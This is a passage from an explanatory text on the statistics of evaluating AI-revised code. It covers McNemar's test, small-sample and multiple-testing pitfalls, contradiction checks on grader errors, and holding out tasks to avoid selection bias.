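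An ordinary comparison of the two pass rates would hide this, because it treats them as if they came from separate sets of tasks. For 210 and 195 passes out of 300, it gives a *z* of only 1.3 because it includes the variation in difficulty between tasks. McNemar's test removes that variation by comparing the two results for each task.

A small set of tasks can miss serious damage. With 60 tasks and similar proportions, revision would repair about 2 programs and break 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*z* = 1.1). A result that is not significant therefore does not show that the code is safe.

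Testing after every round makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5% chance of one at the usual threshold, and over five independent tests the chance of at least one is about 23%. A developer who tests often should use a stricter threshold or retest on new tasks to confirm a drop.

If a developer has no hidden tests, contradictions in the grader's verdicts can reveal some errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check works without knowing the right answer. For a program, the claims could be that `median` returns the right answer for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and that it returns a wrong one. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a grader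 that consistently accepts the wrong claim and rejects the right one, which is what a shared misunderstanding would produce.

Hidden tests also lose their value when the developer uses them to choose a version. Suppose ten versions of the code all have a true pass rate of 65%. On 300 tasks, each version's measured pass rate would typically be off by almost three percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the ten results would be about 69% on average. The chosen version's score is partly luck, as it is when a loop keeps the program with the highest grade.

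The solution is to split the tasks before the loop starts. The developer could use 200 of the 300 to decide when to stop and which round to keep, then run the chosen version once on the remaining 100 and report that result. Choosing one round for all tasks biases the result less than choosing a separate version for each task, because luck has fewer chances to affect the outcome. If the developer looks at the results on the final 100, changes the prompt and tries again, the tests for those tasks are no longer hidden either, and the next measurement needs new ones.
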